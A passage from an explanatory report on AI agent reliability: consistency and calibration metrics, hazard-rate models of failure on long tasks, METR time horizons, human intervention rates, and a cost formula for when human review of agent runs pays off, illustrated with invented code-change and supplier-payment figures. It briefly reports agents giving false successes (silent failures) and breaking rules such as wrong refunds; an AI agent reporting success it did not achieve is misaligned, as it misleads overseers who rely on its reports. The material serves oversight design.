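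| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure | Generally better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared error of the stated confidence | Serves as the overall score for predictability |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | Better in recent models |
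| | Severity | One minus the average harm when the agent breaks a rule | Most violations do low or moderate harm |

The outcome score for one task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always gets the same result and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The even, mixed and all-or-nothing agents would score 0.36, 0.52 and 1. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary. But a weak model can also look consistent by failing at the same tasks each time.

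Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Even that may overstate the improvement, because the overall score partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a Brier-based score equal to its success rate, so that score can rise without the agent getting any better at judging how likely it is to be right.

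The discrimination results matter most for supervision. A shop would like to review only the runs in which the agent says it is unsure, but this works only if the agent is less confident in the runs that fail. On GAIA, some of the newest models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate than earlier models' was, but their confidence was less useful for identifying failed runs.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Under their formula, an agent that does the most serious harm in one run out of 100 still scores 0.99 for safety. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is what the shop would worry about.

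The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so it can't provide a reliability score for a particular shop's agent. It also used a language model to judge violations, which has the weaknesses described earlier. But a shop can easily copy the method by running each test request five times and rewording it as different customers might.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model of this, in which every stretch of work carries the same risk. Reliability engineers call the risk at each moment the hazard rate, so this is a constant-hazard model. If an agent succeeds at half of all tasks of length *h*, its success rate for a task of length *t* is

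success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. If an agent must succeed 90% of the time, its tasks can be only about a seventh as long as those it completes half the time. For 99%, they can be only about a seventieth as long.

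Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer. People succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded at more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but the data also combined people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if nobody corrected anything.

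An agent's errors stay in the prompt, so they might also make later errors more likely. Individual runs suggest this, including the one in which an agent repeated a broken tool call 19 times. A proper test would plant a mistake in the history of some runs and compare their later errors with those of otherwise identical runs.

If errors generally bred more errors, the hazard should rise as a task goes on. A later analysis of METR's data found the opposite, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong. The newer model adds a number *κ*, which describes how the hazard changes:

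success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

A constant hazard corresponds to *κ* = 1. The estimates for agents were mostly around 0.6, which means a falling hazard, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Applied to an agent that succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks, the two models give very different limits:

| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, falling hazard (*κ* = 0.6) |
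|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The falling hazard would raise this agent's chance of success on very long tasks, from 25% to 35% on a 20-hour task. But it puts more of the risk early, which is worse for anyone who needs high reliability. The 99% row is also extremely uncertain. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-hazard model and gives a 99% limit 20 times as long.

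Neither model shows what happens inside a run, because the data compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when each run went wrong. Ord pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. The curve is therefore weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

Still, recovering from errors could help considerably. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of ruining the result at each one. Without checks, it succeeds 67% of the time. If it checks every step, and finds and repairs four out of five errors, the remaining risk is 0.4% per step and the success rate rises to 92%. The run takes about twice as many turns, but in this case the extra turns make it more reliable. The benefit would disappear if each check had a 1.6% chance of ruining the result.

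### METR's time horizons and their limits

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. It records how long human experts take on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | How many times longer the 50% horizon is |
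|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

(Ord quotes the figures for Sonnet, and the forum user tdko the 80% horizon for GPT-5.)

These models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks between a quarter and a fourteenth as long as those they completed 50% of the time. Opus 4.6 can do 14-hour tasks about half the time, but by this estimate it would fail at one in five tasks that take a person an hour, so the 14-hour figure doesn't mean it can reliably finish a morning's work.

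The figure for Opus 4.6 is especially uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally because the agent had nearly exhausted the test.

METR's measurements have become less informative as models have improved. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). In a separate note, METR (2026) calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. It has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible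 systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. By November 2026, METR was also describing AI R&D-relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, so it doesn't tell an operator how long to leave an agent alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. The people who set the times were new to each task, so someone who knows the project well might do a "two-hour" task faster. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99%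 success, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Shortening a task helps more at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces may therefore make each piece much easier, but cutting the pieces further to three minutes may add little. Splitting a job mainly helps because a person or a completion check can stop an error before the next piece builds on it. If nobody checks the results in between and every piece still has to succeed, splitting doesn't make the whole job more reliable.

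### How often people step in

Companies that use agents for long tasks still intervene often. As OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers are giving coding agents increasingly complex work, and the agents are succeeding more often. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. (Fortune (2026) describes the four to eight hours as the agents' own working time, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also gives them as human time.)

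These tasks count as successes even though someone helped, so a success rate from supervised work can't show how often the agent would succeed alone. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's charts leave out runs with an uncertain outcome. The figures count the tasks in which people intervened, not how long the agents worked before someone stepped in.

In newer data that OpenAI published in November 2026, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model, so an average over both would be a poor guide to how much supervision either kind of task needs.

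In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares this in-house data with forecasts drawn from benchmarks. He gives an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

The size of this gap is doubtful, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond the range METR considers reliable. When Naam matched the models more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the in-house tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. But even a much smaller gap would be a good reason for the shop to measure its agent on its own work before relying on a published horizon.

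### When a review is worth its cost

The shop now needs to turn such measurements into a decision. A review helps only when it catches a failure that nobody would otherwise have noticed in time. It pays for itself on average if

*f* × *s* × *d* × (*L* − *V*) > *R*

*f* is the agent's failure rate, *s* is the share of failures that are silent (false successes), and *d* is the share of silent failures that a reviewer catches. *L* is the cost of a silent failure that nobody catches in time, *V* is the cost of one that someone does, and *R* is the cost of reviewing a run. The formula leaves out honest failures because the agent reports them anyway.

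The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose one kind of task and define failure, including forbidden actions as well as wrong results. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. They count it as reliable behaviour when an agent notices that it lacks information and hands the case to a person.

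2. Run the agent several times on each of a set of past cases, in a copy of the shop's systems. Estimate *f* and *s*, and use the upper end of the confidence interval.

3. Decide whether the shop could undo the consequences of a mistake. If it could, a person can review the work afterwards. If not, the review has to come before the action. Restoring an old version of the code takes a minute, but it doesn't bring back customers who left while the checkout was broken.

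4. Estimate the costs. To measure *d*, slip some known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many they find. Someone who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may not read the next one carefully.

5. Compare the two sides of the formula. If a review of every run costs too much, review a random sample so that the shop notices when the failure rate changes.

6. Consider the worst single mistake separately, since an average can make a ruinous but rare error look affordable. If the shop couldn't bear the loss, it should cap the amount or remove the agent's permission, whatever the formula says.

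7. Test again whenever the model, prompt or tools change. As Pan and colleagues point out, evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid.

### A code change and a bank transfer

Suppose the shop uses one agent to adjust the layout of an internal sales report and another to pay suppliers by bank transfer. All the numbers are invented:

| | Code change | Bank transfer of £2,000 |
|---|---|---|
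| Failure rate (*f*) | 20% | 2% |
| Silent share of failures (*s*) | 30% | 50% |
| Silent failures, share of all runs | 6% | 1% |
| Share that a reviewer catches (*d*) | 80% | 90% |
| Cost of a silent failure (*L*) | £40 | £2,000 |
| Cost of a failure caught in time (*V*) | £10 | £5 |
| Average saving from a review | £1.44 | £17.96 |
| Cost of a review (*R*) | £8 | £2 |

The coding agent fails ten times as often but needs less supervision. It can work alone in a separate copy of the code, with a completion check that runs the tests before the change goes live. A programmer might then read one change in ten and restore the old version if something is wrong. Reviewing every change would be worthwhile only if about a third of all runs were silent failures.

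But if the same agent worked on the shop's checkout, someone should review each change before it goes live. The code would be just as easy to restore, but if a silent fault cost £3,000 in lost orders, each review would save about £144 on average.

For the bank transfer, a person should approve every payment. The agent can prepare it, and the person checks the supplier, account number and amount against the invoice before releasing the money. The agent shouldn't have access to the tool that releases payments. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for the person, because agents that share a model tend to fail on the same cases.

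The shop could drop the approval only if silent failures fell below about 0.11% of payments, or one in 900. By the rule of thumb used earlier, showing this would take about 2,700 test payments with no silent failures. Few small businesses could run such a test, and a new model would make the results out of date.

Smaller payments need less supervision. If reviewing a refund costs £1 and the other figures stay the same as for the bank transfer, approval is worth its cost only for refunds above about £116. With a silent failure rate of 3%, the threshold falls to £42, so the £40 refund for the broken kettle would still go through without review. The shop should also limit how much the agent can refund in a day, because the same misunderstanding could lead it to make a hundred wrong payments, each under the threshold.
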